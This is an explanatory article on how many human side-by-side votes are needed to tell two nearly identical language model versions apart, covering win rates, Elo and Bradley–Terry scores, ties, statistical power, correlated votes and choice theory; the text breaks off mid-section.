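# How well people can tell two nearly identical versions of a language model apart in side-by-side votes

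## What a vote between two versions of a model measures

Companies that build large language models often show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They do this because benchmarks, the automatic tests with known right answers, cover only part of what users want from a chatbot and measure little about tone, length, or what a good answer leaves out. Public leaderboards use the same kind of vote to rank models from many companies. The results are easy to interpret when one model is clearly stronger, but much harder when the two models are nearly the same, which is common inside a company between releases.

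Suppose a developer has an old checkpoint (a saved state of a model) and a new one with some extra training. Raters compare the two on 1,000 prompts and prefer the new one 510 times and the old one 490 times. In the long run, people might choose the new version exactly 50% of the time, but 48% or 54% would also fit this result, since chance alone can easily move the share in 1,000 votes by three percentage points either way. Lee (2026) warns in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that such an inconclusive comparison is not evidence that two models are equivalent. Even a developer who knew the exact long-run figure would not know why it was so close to 50%, which matters for deciding what to do next.

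### Which versions are closely matched

Two versions are closely matched when they share most of their training and differ by a late update, a setting or a date. The most familiar cases are dated releases of one model, such as gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, which OpenAI issued in March and June 2023. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Arena, a public website (earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena) where visitors vote on answers from anonymous models. They separated these "version" pairs from pairs such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, which come from one developer and one generation but are not closely matched, because they differ almost ninefold in size.

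Neighbouring checkpoints of a single training run are often even more alike, but outsiders seldom see them. Compressed copies are also nearly identical to the original, since the developer stores the same model with less precise numbers to save memory. Public rankings do include near-identical versions. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 includes an Nvidia model in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, and a Claude Haiku 5.5 entered under the setting "High". The most extreme case is one model entered under two names. Any lead one entry gains is then due to chance, so a double entry is a useful check on a voting system.

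### Two ways of asking people

In a side-by-side vote, one person sees two answers to the same prompt, without model names, and picks the better one or calls a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that collects such votes. The visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes or keeps chatting until one model seems better. The visitor can also choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, and the operators filter out conversations in which a model or company name came up.

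Developers run the same kind of vote privately, with hired raters. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic randomised which model's answer appeared in position A and which in B, in case raters tended to favour one side. They also slowed the faster model to the speed of the slower one, because speed can reveal which model is answering. These precautions matter more as the versions get closer. A bias of two percentage points makes little difference when one model wins 70% of the votes, but it can reverse the result when the true figure is 51%.

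In a live A/B test, the developer divides its users at random, gives each group one version, and compares how the groups rate the answers or how they behave. Nobody sees both answers. OpenAI describes running small tests of this type before release and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and usage patterns. It also looks at side-by-side preferences, so in practice the two methods mix. In a side-by-side vote, the person and the prompt are the same for both answers, so differences between people or between prompts largely cancel, whereas in a live test they remain as noise that random assignment evens out only on average. But users in a live test are doing their own work, possibly for weeks, and can react to things that a single pair of answers would never show.

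Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which the site updated in April 2026, lets a developer test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels but requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available. A developer therefore cannot compare two unreleased checkpoints directly, and has to infer how they would do against each other from how each did against public models.

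### Win rate, margin and Elo points

Some votes name a winner, and these are the decisive votes. The win rate is the share of decisive votes that one version wins. Lee writes it as p and defines the preference margin as its distance from an even split:

δ = p − 1/2

A win rate of 55% has a margin of 0.05, and the developer's 51% has a margin of 0.01.

Ties complicate this because they are common. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that roughly 30–40% of the votes in three public Arena datasets were draws. Lee leaves ties out, reasoning that they don't show which version voters prefer, and treats the result as a best case for detecting a difference. The other convention is to count a tie as half a win and half a loss, as in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by the group that started the site.

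The win rate depends a good deal on how ties are counted. Suppose 1,000 people vote on two versions and 440 call a tie, the share that Bakshi and colleagues found for version pairs. Of the other 560 votes, the new version wins 308 and the old one 252. Without the ties, the new version's win rate is 308/560, or 55%. With ties as half wins, it is (308 + 220)/1,000, or 52.8%. If a share t of the votes are ties, counting them as half wins multiplies the margin over 50% by 1 − t, which shrinks the lead but doesn't change which version is ahead.

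Leaderboards go one step further and turn win rates into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each model a single number s and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The analyst picks the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. This statistical model is at the core of the code LMArena has released for its leaderboards.

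For display, leaderboards stretch the scores to the range that chess players know from the Elo rating system. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call this step "purely cosmetic" and describe it as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000. (The factor of 400 goes with a formula in powers of 10. For the formula above, in powers of e, it is about 174.) On the Elo scale a win rate p corresponds to a gap of

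400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points.

| Win rate | Margin δ | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | about 7 |
| 52% | 0.02 | about 14 |
| 55% | 0.05 | about 35 |
| 60% | 0.10 | about 70 |
| 64% | 0.14 | about 100 |

Near an even split, a one-percentage-point change in win rate therefore corresponds to about seven Elo points. In December 2023, LMSYS listed the June version of GPT-3.5-turbo at 1112 and the March version at 1106. That six-point gap corresponds to a predicted win rate of 50.9% for the June version, very close to the developer's 51 to 49. The treatment of ties also changes the Elo gap. In the example above, the two versions are about 35 points apart if only the 560 decisive votes are counted, and about 19 points apart if all 1,000 votes are counted with ties as half wins.

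The scores assume that a model does not change, which particularly affects close pairs. Arena began with an online version of Elo, which adjusts the ratings after every battle and so gives recent battles more weight. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but not fixed checkpoints. LMSYS later moved to Bradley–Terry, where the order of the votes does not affect the scores. At the same time, it separated the votes for the dated versions of GPT-4, which it had previously pooled under one name.

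The gap between two versions' scores also draws on votes that didn't compare them directly. Under Bradley–Terry, log odds add, so how often A beats C and how often C beats B determine how often A should beat B. By Bakshi and colleagues' count, about 89% of the votes in the Arena log are between unrelated models, so a reported gap between two versions of one model depends mostly on how each did against unrelated models. Whether that gap matches what people choose when they see the two versions side by side has to be tested.

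### Noisy impressions and the trouble with thresholds

Why should a better answer win only 51% or 60% of the time? The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone offered an explanation in 1927, for judgments such as which of two weights feels heavier. In his model each item produces an impression in the person judging, and the impression varies from one occasion to the next. Applied to chatbot answers, the impression of an answer from version A is

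U_A = s_A + ε_A

where s_A is the average appeal of A's answers and ε_A is a random part with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ. The random part takes in everything that varies from vote to vote, including the prompt, the luck of the particular answer, and the reader's taste and attention. The reader votes for whichever impression is larger at that moment. If the two random parts are independent (a doubtful assumption for near-copies, whose strengths and failings tend to coincide), then

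P(A beats B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% when the two versions are equally appealing. Bradley–Terry describes almost the same curve with a slightly different assumption about the noise.

The win rate rises smoothly with the gap in appeal, with no point at which a difference suddenly becomes visible. A gap of 0.035σ gives a win rate of 51%, 0.18σ gives 55%, and 0.95σ gives 75%. When perception researchers report a threshold, they choose a success rate, often 75%, and report the gap at which people reach it. If they chose 55% instead, the threshold for the same people and answers would be less than a fifth as large.

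The claim that people cannot tell two versions apart is incomplete without a success rate. At the 75% standard, a pair with a win rate of 60% is below threshold, and any one reader's vote is a poor guide to which version is better. But a thousand such votes would split about 600 to 400, which would almost never happen by chance if the versions were evenly matched. Pooled votes can therefore reveal a difference that no single voter picks out reliably. The number of votes needed grows with the square of the reduction in the margin, so halving the margin takes about four times as many votes. Preferring one answer is also different from noticing a difference, because a reader may see clearly that two answers differ and still not care which one they get.

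### Why a result comes out near 50%

Two models can write different answers and still have a win rate near 50%. In the early Arena data of Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4-0613 and Mistral Medium, which come from different companies, had a win rate of 0.50 over 566 battles. When two versions of the same model are this closely matched, the developer has to consider whether their answers seldom differ, whether raters miss the differences, and whether raters notice them but disagree about which answer is better.

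People may struggle to tell two versions of a model apart because the answers seldom differ. A late update may change how a model handles medical questions or long pieces of code but leave its other answers almost unchanged. Bakshi and colleagues compared the wording of Arena answers and found that pairs of versions were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more similar than the average pair. Those pairs also tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models.

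The type of prompt also affects how often votes end in a draw. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 Arena prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps. This is compatible with the extra ties between versions if ties come from similar answers rather than similar ratings. Bakshi and colleagues did find that pairs of models with more similar wording tied more often. A developer who tests two checkpoints on easy factual prompts can therefore expect to see many ties and learn little about the update from the win rate.

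It is harder to establish that voters failed to see a difference between two models. Askell and colleagues had contractors compare models ranging from about 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 52 billion. Scores rose steadily up to 13 billion and then hardly moved. The researchers did not believe that their two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the raters, who were hired through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, received only simple instructions and had a reason to finish quickly. That explanation is plausible, but the votes can't confirm it, because the scores would look the same if the two models really had been equally helpful on the tasks the contractors tried. The same contractors did notice some differences. They preferred a model that ran with a long instructive prompt to a copy trained to behave as if the prompt were there about 53%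 of the time, though the researchers regarded this as weak evidence.

Disagreement among voters can also produce a win rate near 50%. An update that makes answers shorter will please some people and annoy others, and if the two groups are about equal in size, the win rate will be close to 50% even though nearly every voter has a firm opinion. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models and two electorates. In one electorate, 60% of voters rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, ten groups of equal size each have a different ranking. Every head-to-head result is the same in both electorates, so Bradley–Terry cannot distinguish them. If the two opposed groups in the first electorate were 51% and 49% of voters, every pair of models would split 51 to 49, which matches the developer's result,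 even though no voter is indifferent.

Ties are a partial clue to why a vote is close, since practically identical answers should produce many ties, while divided preferences should produce decisive votes in both directions. Ties are unavailable if the test forces a choice, and raters who miss a real difference will choose "tie" as readily as raters who have no difference to see. Reading a sample of the paired answers shows how often they differ. Showing the same pair to the same person twice helps distinguish preference from guessing, because a person with a stable preference is more likely to repeat the choice.

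These causes can operate together, and a small overall margin may come from a large effect on a few prompts. Suppose the two versions give noticeably different answers on 10% of prompts, and 70% of raters prefer the new version there. On the remaining 90% they choose at random. The new version's win rate is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 52%

or about 14 Elo points. A developer who saw only the 52% could not distinguish this from a faint improvement spread over every prompt. Nor could the developer rule out an improvement that all raters welcome on 4% of prompts, which gives 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5, again 52%. For a company whose customers mostly send prompts of the affected kind, the difference between these cases is considerable.

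The win rate in this example also depends on how often raters call a tie. If they called a tie on every prompt where the answers were alike, only the 10% of prompts where the answers differed would yield decisive votes, and the new version's win rate would be 70%. If 44% of all votes were ties, all of them on the alike prompts, the new version would win 30 of every 56 decisive votes, or just under 54%. The two versions are the same in both cases, and counting each tie as half a win gives 52% for both.

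Researchers and users draw different lessons from results of this size. Some think an inconclusive result often hides a real difference that the testers collected too few votes to detect. Others think people separate near-copies more sharply than scores predict, because when two answers are similar, the choice depends on the few details that differ. More sceptical readers think leaderboard gaps between close versions are mostly due to noise and to selection, which occurs because a developer can test many variants and publish the best. Still others think votes miss changes that experienced users notice, since a quick choice between two answers may not reveal what regular use does.

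## The view that close comparisons fail for want of votes

Two checkpoints with different parameters will answer at least some prompts differently. All possible votes would then split exactly 50–50 only by coincidence, so there is almost always some difference to detect. On this view, the developer who counted 510 votes for the new version and 490 for the old one has learned mainly that 1,000 votes were too few. Lee concludes that inconclusive human evaluations are often too small, and that a result deserves little trust in either direction unless the testers can show that their test was large enough.

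The arithmetic behind the view is old and hardly anyone disputes it. How many inconclusive results it explains in practice is less certain.

### How many votes a small difference takes

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. Calculating the number of votes needed to reach that power takes three steps.

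If the two versions are evenly matched and n people cast independent, decisive votes, the share that the new version wins will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 1 / (2√n)

For 1,000 votes that is 1.6 percentage points.

At the usual 5% significance level, a tester reports a difference only if one version's share of the votes is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50%, because a normally distributed quantity falls that far from its mean by chance only 5% of the time. With n votes, the threshold is therefore 1.96/(2√n) away from 50%, or 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 votes.

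Now let the true win rate be 1/2 + δ. The observed shares centre on that figure instead, with almost the same spread as long as δ is small. For 80% of tests to cross the line, the centre has to lie 0.84 standard deviations beyond it, and for 90% of tests 1.28. For 80% power this means

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) / (2√n)

Solving for n gives the general formula:

n ≈ (z for significance + z for power)² / (4δ²)

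At 5% significance this comes to 1.96/δ² for 80% power and 2.63/δ² for 90%.

| True win rate | Decisive votes, 80% power | Decisive votes, 90% power | All votes, 90% power, if 44% are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 | about 26,300 | about 46,900 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 6,600 | about 11,700 |
| 55% | about 785 | about 1,050 | about 1,880 |
| 60% | about 196 | about 263 | about 470 |

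The formula slightly overstates the number of votes needed at larger margins, because votes vary a little less there than at an even split. For a 65% win rate at 90% power, the formula gives 117 votes, while *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models that grade medical answers, gives about 114.

On this view, the developer's test was weak. With 1,000 decisive votes, a true win rate of 51% would produce a significant result only about 10% of the time. The true rate would have to be about 54.4% to produce one 80% of the time.

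Ties raise the total number of votes needed. The last column shows the total at the share of ties that Bakshi and colleagues found between versions of one model. If a share t of the votes are ties, the developer has to collect n/(1 − t) votes to get n decisive ones. Counting ties as half wins requires the same total, because the margin and the variance of the votes are both multiplied by 1 − t. Lee reports a larger increase for half wins, about 60% more judgments for a pair at the tenth percentile of margins. That figure matches a calculation that squares the reduced margin but leaves the variance unchanged, so it is probably too high.

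Live A/B tests need even larger samples, because both groups contribute noise. To detect a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of users who rate an answer well, with 80% power, a developer needs about 39,200 ratings in each group. The total of about 78,400 is four times the number of votes a side-by-side test needs to detect a 51% win rate. Measures of behaviour can require more users still. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) describes eight experiments on website design, with a median of 2.4 million users, that lacked the power to measure effects on purchases and revenue per user within a practical time.

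### Earlier warnings from language research

Researchers who study computer-generated text ran into this problem before chatbots were common. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A test with 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, but a test with 25 people detects it only about 30% of the time.

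They then collected 117 comparisons from papers at EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing. In each, people had rated a new system and its best rival on a scale. In 69% of the experiments, people had rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three raters per item. To estimate what such a design can detect, Card and colleagues simulated experiments using the variation between raters and between items in several large datasets. With the variation typical of most of those datasets, three raters and 100 items were enough only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when raters varied less, detecting a difference of 0.05 took ten or more ratings of each item. These figures are for ratings rather than side-by-side votes, so they do not carry over directly, but a late update is unlikely to produce a difference anywhere near 0.2.

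*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cited a median of 100 texts per human evaluation and reported that only 23% of papers on text generation included a statistical analysis. It also gave a reason to expect the problem to grow. Good models may differ less often or more subtly, and people then need more judgments to tell them apart.

A later study, *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024), reached the more optimistic conclusion that 50 articles were enough. Hired annotators ranked three models' summaries of news articles, 100 from each of three sources. The researchers then drew 1,000 smaller samples from those same articles and found that the winner never changed with 50 articles.

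But the three models, FlanT5-XXL, StableLM and GPT-4, were very different from one another, and for most pairs the preference was strong. The closest pair on one source, CNN/Daily Mail, was StableLM and FlanT5, with 54% preferring StableLM, and there the winner changed in at least one sample of 25. Detecting a true 54% preference with 80% power takes about 1,230 decisive votes. Redrawing from the same 100 articles also shows only whether a small sample agrees with the 100, not whether the 100 agree with the larger population of articles and readers. Even if all three annotators for that source ranked every article and all 300 judgments were independent, an observed 54% would be compatible with anything from about 48% to 60%. The advice of Shaib and colleagues is sound for choosing between dissimilar models, but it gives a developer comparing two checkpoints no reason to stop at 50.

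### Lee's argument and the Arena data

Lee brought the question to chatbot votes. The theoretical part of the paper treats each vote as adding a little information to a running total. It measures this information by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here describes how quickly the votes become distinguishable from tosses of a fair coin. For small margins, one decisive vote adds about 2δ², where δ is the preferred version's share of the votes minus one half. A vote between versions at 60% to 40% therefore adds about 0.02, and a vote at 51% to 49% adds 0.0002. A test with 5% significance and 90% power needs a total of about 5.25 whatever the margin, which takes about 263 votes at 60% to 40% or 26,300 at 51% to 49%.

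A better statistical method might need fewer than 26,300 votes, but a few hundred would not be enough. Lee proves that, for any test, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least half of e^−K, where K is the total information. If those probabilities are 5% and 10%, the bound implies that detecting a true win rate of 51% takes at least 6,000 decisive votes.

Choosing prompts more carefully might help if a few types of prompt carry most of the difference between the models. A tester can then collect a few votes on every type, keep the 10–30% of types with the largest apparent margins, and collect the remaining votes on those. If the difference is spread thinly over all types, in theory no scheme for distributing the votes does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion to how often it occurs. Lee compared the two-stage scheme with proportional sampling by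 replaying stored Arena votes, with the prompts grouped into coarse types such as language, and found no gain on average.

Closely matched versions may be the exception. An update often changes one kind of answer, as in the earlier example where a 70% win rate on a tenth of the prompts became 52% overall. Detecting the 52% with 90% power takes about 6,600 decisive votes, while detecting the 70% on the affected prompts alone takes 66. A developer who knows what the update was supposed to change, and wants to find out whether the change worked, therefore needs far fewer votes. An outsider who doesn't know what the company changed between two dated releases has to find the affected prompts first.

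Lee examined the 34 pairs of models that had at least 200 decisive votes against each other in a set of Chatbot Arena data, excluding ties. Six pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among these six was 0.072, equivalent to a win rate of about 57%. Detecting a margin of that size with 90% power takes about 506 decisive votes, and Lee estimates that a pair typically gets 500 or fewer in the Arena. Pairs that looked close after 50 votes still looked close after 200, so the six small margins were not early flukes.

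However, most of the 34 pairs were easy to tell apart. The median margin was 0.321, a win rate of 82%, which 26 votes are enough to detect. According to the paper's abstract, most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgments than people usually collect. The paper's own Arena figures support only the narrower claim that a minority of well-sampled pairs are hard to resolve.

Even the size of that minority is uncertain. If the 34 pairs were a random sample of all pairs, the true share of close ones could be anywhere from about 8% to 34%. Lee's interval for the tenth-percentile margin is 0.057 to 0.186, which corresponds to a requirement of about 810 votes at the low end and 76 at the high end. (An appendix on ties gives this margin as 0.133, while the main text gives 0.082, although both exclude ties.) But the pairs are not a random sample. According to Lee, comparisons with a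 clear winner tended to attract more votes, which would make close pairs more common in general than among the 34. That is plausible, but the 34 pairs cannot confirm it because the selection left out the pairs with fewer votes.

Lee also found many close pairs elsewhere, including 27 of 66 pairs (41%) in BigCodeArena, where people vote on programs after running them. But the minimum for this figure was much lower, at ten decisive votes per pair. With ten votes, a model that truly wins 65% of the time has a 46% chance of getting four to six wins and so counting as close. Some of the 27 pairs may therefore be easy comparisons with too little data.

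The paper does not single out versions of one model, which is the main limit on applying its evidence to the developer's problem. Most Arena votes compare unrelated models, so most of the 34 pairs are probably unrelated too. The near-ties that Lee found, at around 57%, are also much further from even than the 51% or 52% that a late update might produce. For versions that close, the argument for more votes depends on the formula, and the Arena data do little to strengthen or weaken it.

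### The fifty-vote pilot

The formula needs a value for δ, which is the very thing the developer is trying to find out. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes. In the paper's worked example, one model wins 56% of 50 votes, so the estimated margin is 0.06 and the full test needs

2.63 / 0.06² ≈ 731 votes.

This number is less precise than it looks. Fifty-six per cent of 50 votes is 28 votes. If one of those voters had chosen the other answer, the share would have been 54% and the implied requirement about 1,640 votes. With one more vote in favour, the share would have been 58% and the requirement about 410. The 95% interval around 28 wins out of 50 runs from roughly 42% to 69%. At the top of that range, 73 votes would be enough, but the range also includes 50%, at which no number of votes would be enough.

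A pilot can also lead a developer to run a test that has little chance of reaching significance. If the true win rate is 51%, a 50-vote pilot will show 56% or more almost three times in ten. A developer who then collects 731 votes has about an 8% chance of a significant result. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn about this practice in general, because preliminary data come from small samples and researchers tend to follow them up when the effect looks large. A 50-vote pilot can do little more than separate a lopsided pair from a close one.

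A safer starting point is the smallest win rate that would change the decision. If the developer would release the new version only for a win rate of at least 55%, the table gives about 1,050 decisive votes, and no pilot is necessary. Gelman and Carlin also see a risk in this approach, because the smallest effect that matters may be larger than the real effect. That risk is tolerable for a release decision, because a developer loses little by missing an improvement too small to matter.

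Calculating power from the observed result has a similar problem. Card and colleagues advise against it because it only restates the p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven between evenly matched versions). If the observed share is exactly at the threshold for significance and is also the true win rate, half of all repeat tests will be significant. Any share below the threshold therefore implies power below about 50%. A developer who puts the observed 51% into the formula will conclude that the test was too small, and would conclude the same even if both versions were the same model.

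Too few votes could explain any inconclusive result, so that explanation is not evidence that a difference worth finding exists. This weakens the boldest form of the view. The interval around the result is more informative. If one version wins 510 of 1,000 votes, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 47.9% to 54.1%. Those votes cannot settle which version is ahead, but they are hard to reconcile with a win rate of 55% or more. Deciding whether the range is narrow enough to call the two versions equivalent requires an equivalence test, with a limit set in advance.

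### Votes that are not independent

The formula assumes that each vote is a fresh draw, but votes by the same person tend to agree. A rater who likes short answers will keep choosing the terser version, and that rater's twentieth vote adds less than the first. Statisticians describe this with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if two votes from one person are no more alike than votes from two strangers and 1 if they always coincide. When each person casts m votes, n votes are worth only

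n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If 50 hired raters cast 20 votes each and ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 votes are worth about 345. More votes from the same 50 people help less and less, and the effective number can never exceed 50/0.1, or 500. Recruiting new raters has no such ceiling.

Lee includes a table of how correlation between votes raises the number required. For a 55% win rate, a correlation of 0.0001 raises it from 1,051 to 1,174, and at a correlation of 0.001 no number of votes is enough. The table treats all the votes as a single cluster, as though one person had cast them. Lee chose this as a deliberately pessimistic case, since almost every Arena prompt appears only once for a given pair of models, so the votes have no natural grouping by prompt. With many small clusters, the same correlation would raise the requirement far less.

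The single cluster represents a real kind of error, one that all the votes share. A correlation of 0.001 equals a common shift in the win rate with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Such a shift might arise, for example, if one version loads faster or appears more often in the favoured position. More votes cannot average it out because it affects every vote. To detect a true win rate of 51% with 90% power, a developer would have to keep shared errors to about 0.3 points, however many people vote.

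Lee also checked for correlation in the Arena votes and reported almost none. But the check grouped votes by prompt, and more than 99.9% of those groups contained a single vote, so it could hardly have detected any. It also did not group votes by voter. If a few enthusiasts cast many of the votes on a pair, the effective number of votes could be well below the actual count, and this check would not show it.

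With a small panel, the result of a significance test can depend heavily on whether ratings are grouped by sentence or by rater. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight models summarised the emotion of a sentence in emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated all eight models' output for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. The usual test, which treats the sentences as the independent units, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. A test that treated the raters as the units found none. With only three raters, the second test had little power, so its result does not show that the models are equal. But the raters all agreed on the direction of the difference for only 5 of the 28 pairs, and removing one rater changed the top model in two of the three possible cases. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that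 a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that no number of extra sentences could make up for having only three.

Rating emojis is an unusually subjective task, and the models came from different companies. Still, the same arithmetic applies to a developer with a small team of raters, and it is safer to count people than votes. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) did so in a study of a personalised assistant, where 34 participants each made several A/B choices. Counted as 34 observations, the study was large enough to detect a preference of about 74%. The participants chose the personalised answer 62% of the time. By the formula, detecting a preference of that size at 80% power would take about 136 people, so the paper treats the figure as descriptive.

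Automatic benchmarks have a related problem when testers run the same question several times. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, cites work by Evan Miller in which standard errors that account for the repetition were more than three times as large as those that ignore it. If the same ratio held for human votes, a developer would need nine times as many votes to reach a given precision.

### Why small tests that succeed exaggerate

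A significant result from a small test can mislead the developer, because a small test can detect a slight difference only by overestimating it. With 1,000 votes, the new version needs at least 53.1% of them to count as the winner. If its true win rate is 51%, every significant result in its favour will overstate the margin at least threefold.

Gelman and Carlin describe the damage with two quantities. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The other is the share of significant results that point the wrong way. At 80% power the ratio is a harmless 1.12. It grows quickly once power falls below about 50%, and errors of direction become a concern when power is below about 10%. The same calculation for a version that truly wins 51% of decisive votes gives these values:

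| Decisive votes | Power | Exaggeration of the margin | Significant results that favour the worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6% | 8.3 times | 21% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.8 times | 5% |
| 5,000 | 29% | 1.8 times | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 81% | 1.1 times | practically none |

Significance alone does not prevent this, since all the results behind the last two columns were significant. Card and colleagues found the same pattern in an example with automatic scoring, where one model is two percentage points more accurate than another and the two agree on 90% of questions. With 500 questions, the power is about 25%, and a significant result will on average show nearly twice the true improvement. With 2,000 questions, the power is close to 80% and the exaggeration almost vanishes. They also warn against collecting data until the result becomes significant, because a tester willing to continue indefinitely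 will always reach significance.

A 2023 article in the *Journal of Consumer Research* reported that rounding the corners of a website button raised clicks by 55%. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) compares that figure with the results of much larger tests, which suggested little or no effect.

A developer who runs many small comparisons can make the same error repeatedly. If a company tests 100 updates, each with a true win rate of 51%, and adopts those that win by a statistically significant margin in 1,000 decisive votes each, it will adopt about nine. Their measured win rates will average 53.8%, so the company will expect nearly four times the improvement it actually made.

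## The view that people separate near-copies more sharply than scores predict

A developer planning a test often takes the expected win rate from leaderboard scores. If the new version is 35 Elo points above the old one, the scores predict that it will win 55% of the decisive votes between them, and a test with 90% power needs about 1,050 such votes. Choice theory gives a reason to expect a higher win rate. People comparing two nearly identical options can ignore what the options share and decide on the few details that differ, so a small advantage counts for more than it would between unrelated options. If this holds for chatbots, a test of two nearly identical versions needs fewer votes than their scores imply.

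### Bicycles, rectangles and one score per option

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that every option has a fixed strength and that people choose each option in proportion to its strength. For a choice between two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then under this model A must beat C at 6 to 1.

The economist Gérard Debreu objected the next year with an example about music. A listener is choosing between a Debussy quartet and a recording of a Beethoven symphony, and then a second recording of the same symphony is added. Under Luce's rule, the second recording takes choices from the quartet and the first recording in proportion to their strengths, although one would expect it to take them mostly from the first recording.

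*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells a story, credited to the statistician L. J. Savage, that makes a similar point with two options at a time. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child still hesitates between the improved bicycle and the pony, but immediately picks the improved bicycle over the plain one. One score per option cannot produce this pattern, because if the plain bicycle and the pony have equal scores, the improved bicycle should beat both equally often.

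Experiments have repeatedly found this pattern. In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo reported hundreds of decisions by prison inmates in Michigan picking the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had equal areas, and the inmates chose each half the time. They picked a third, slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape, although the difference in area was the same.

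A similar pattern appears in choices between lotteries. He and Natenzon describe a 2012 experiment with 21 students, in which the researchers adjusted a safe lottery and a risky one until each student chose them about equally often. When the students were then offered a lottery slightly better than the safe one, they chose it over the safe one 95% of the time and over the risky one 78% of the time.

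Some of this work began as a direct test of Debreu's objection. *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects* (Becker and DeGroot, 1974), a reprint of a 1963 paper written with Jacob Marschak, reports an experiment on the situations Debreu had suggested.

He and Natenzon study a family of models that allows for these results by dividing the difference in value by a distance:

P(A beats B) = F((u_A − u_B) / d(A, B))

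Here u is the value of an option, d measures how different the two options are, and F is an increasing curve that passes through 50% when the values are equal. When the values differ, a smaller d moves the win rate further from 50%. In *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) build a related theory on the premise that shared features make options easier to compare if the difference in value stays the same. Their measures predicted errors and inconsistency in experimental choices.

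The distance makes these models more flexible than Bradley–Terry, but they still rule out some results. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 86% of the time. The models of He and Natenzon require only that A's win rate against C exceed 60%, so they still rank A above C but don't fix the exact odds.

### Why shared noise sharpens a comparison

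Thurstone's model leads to the same conclusion. In this model, an impression is an average appeal s plus noise with standard deviation σ. The simple form assumes that the noise in the two impressions is independent, but for near-copies it should be correlated. For example, a reader who dislikes bullet points will mark down both answers if both use them, and a prompt that gets a poor answer from one version will probably get a poor answer from the other.

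If the correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference between the two impressions is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

and the win rate becomes

P(A beats B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

Anything the two impressions share cancels out in the comparison. As their correlation ρ rises, less noise remains, and the same gap in appeal produces a higher win rate. A gap of 0.18σ gives a win rate of 55% when ρ is 0, 57% when ρ is 0.47, and 66% when ρ is 0.9.

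The correlation can only magnify an existing gap, and a late update usually leaves a small one. Both the gap in appeal and the noise are smaller between two checkpoints than between two unrelated models, and the win rate depends on which shrinks more. If the gap is half as large, the correlation has to rise from 0 to 0.75 to keep the win rate the same. The theory therefore predicts that near-copies' win rates will be further from 50% than their scores imply, but not necessarily far from 50%.

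### The multiplier in Arena votes

Bakshi and colleagues tested this prediction on the large Arena log, which contains votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They extended Bradley–Terry with a multiplier k:

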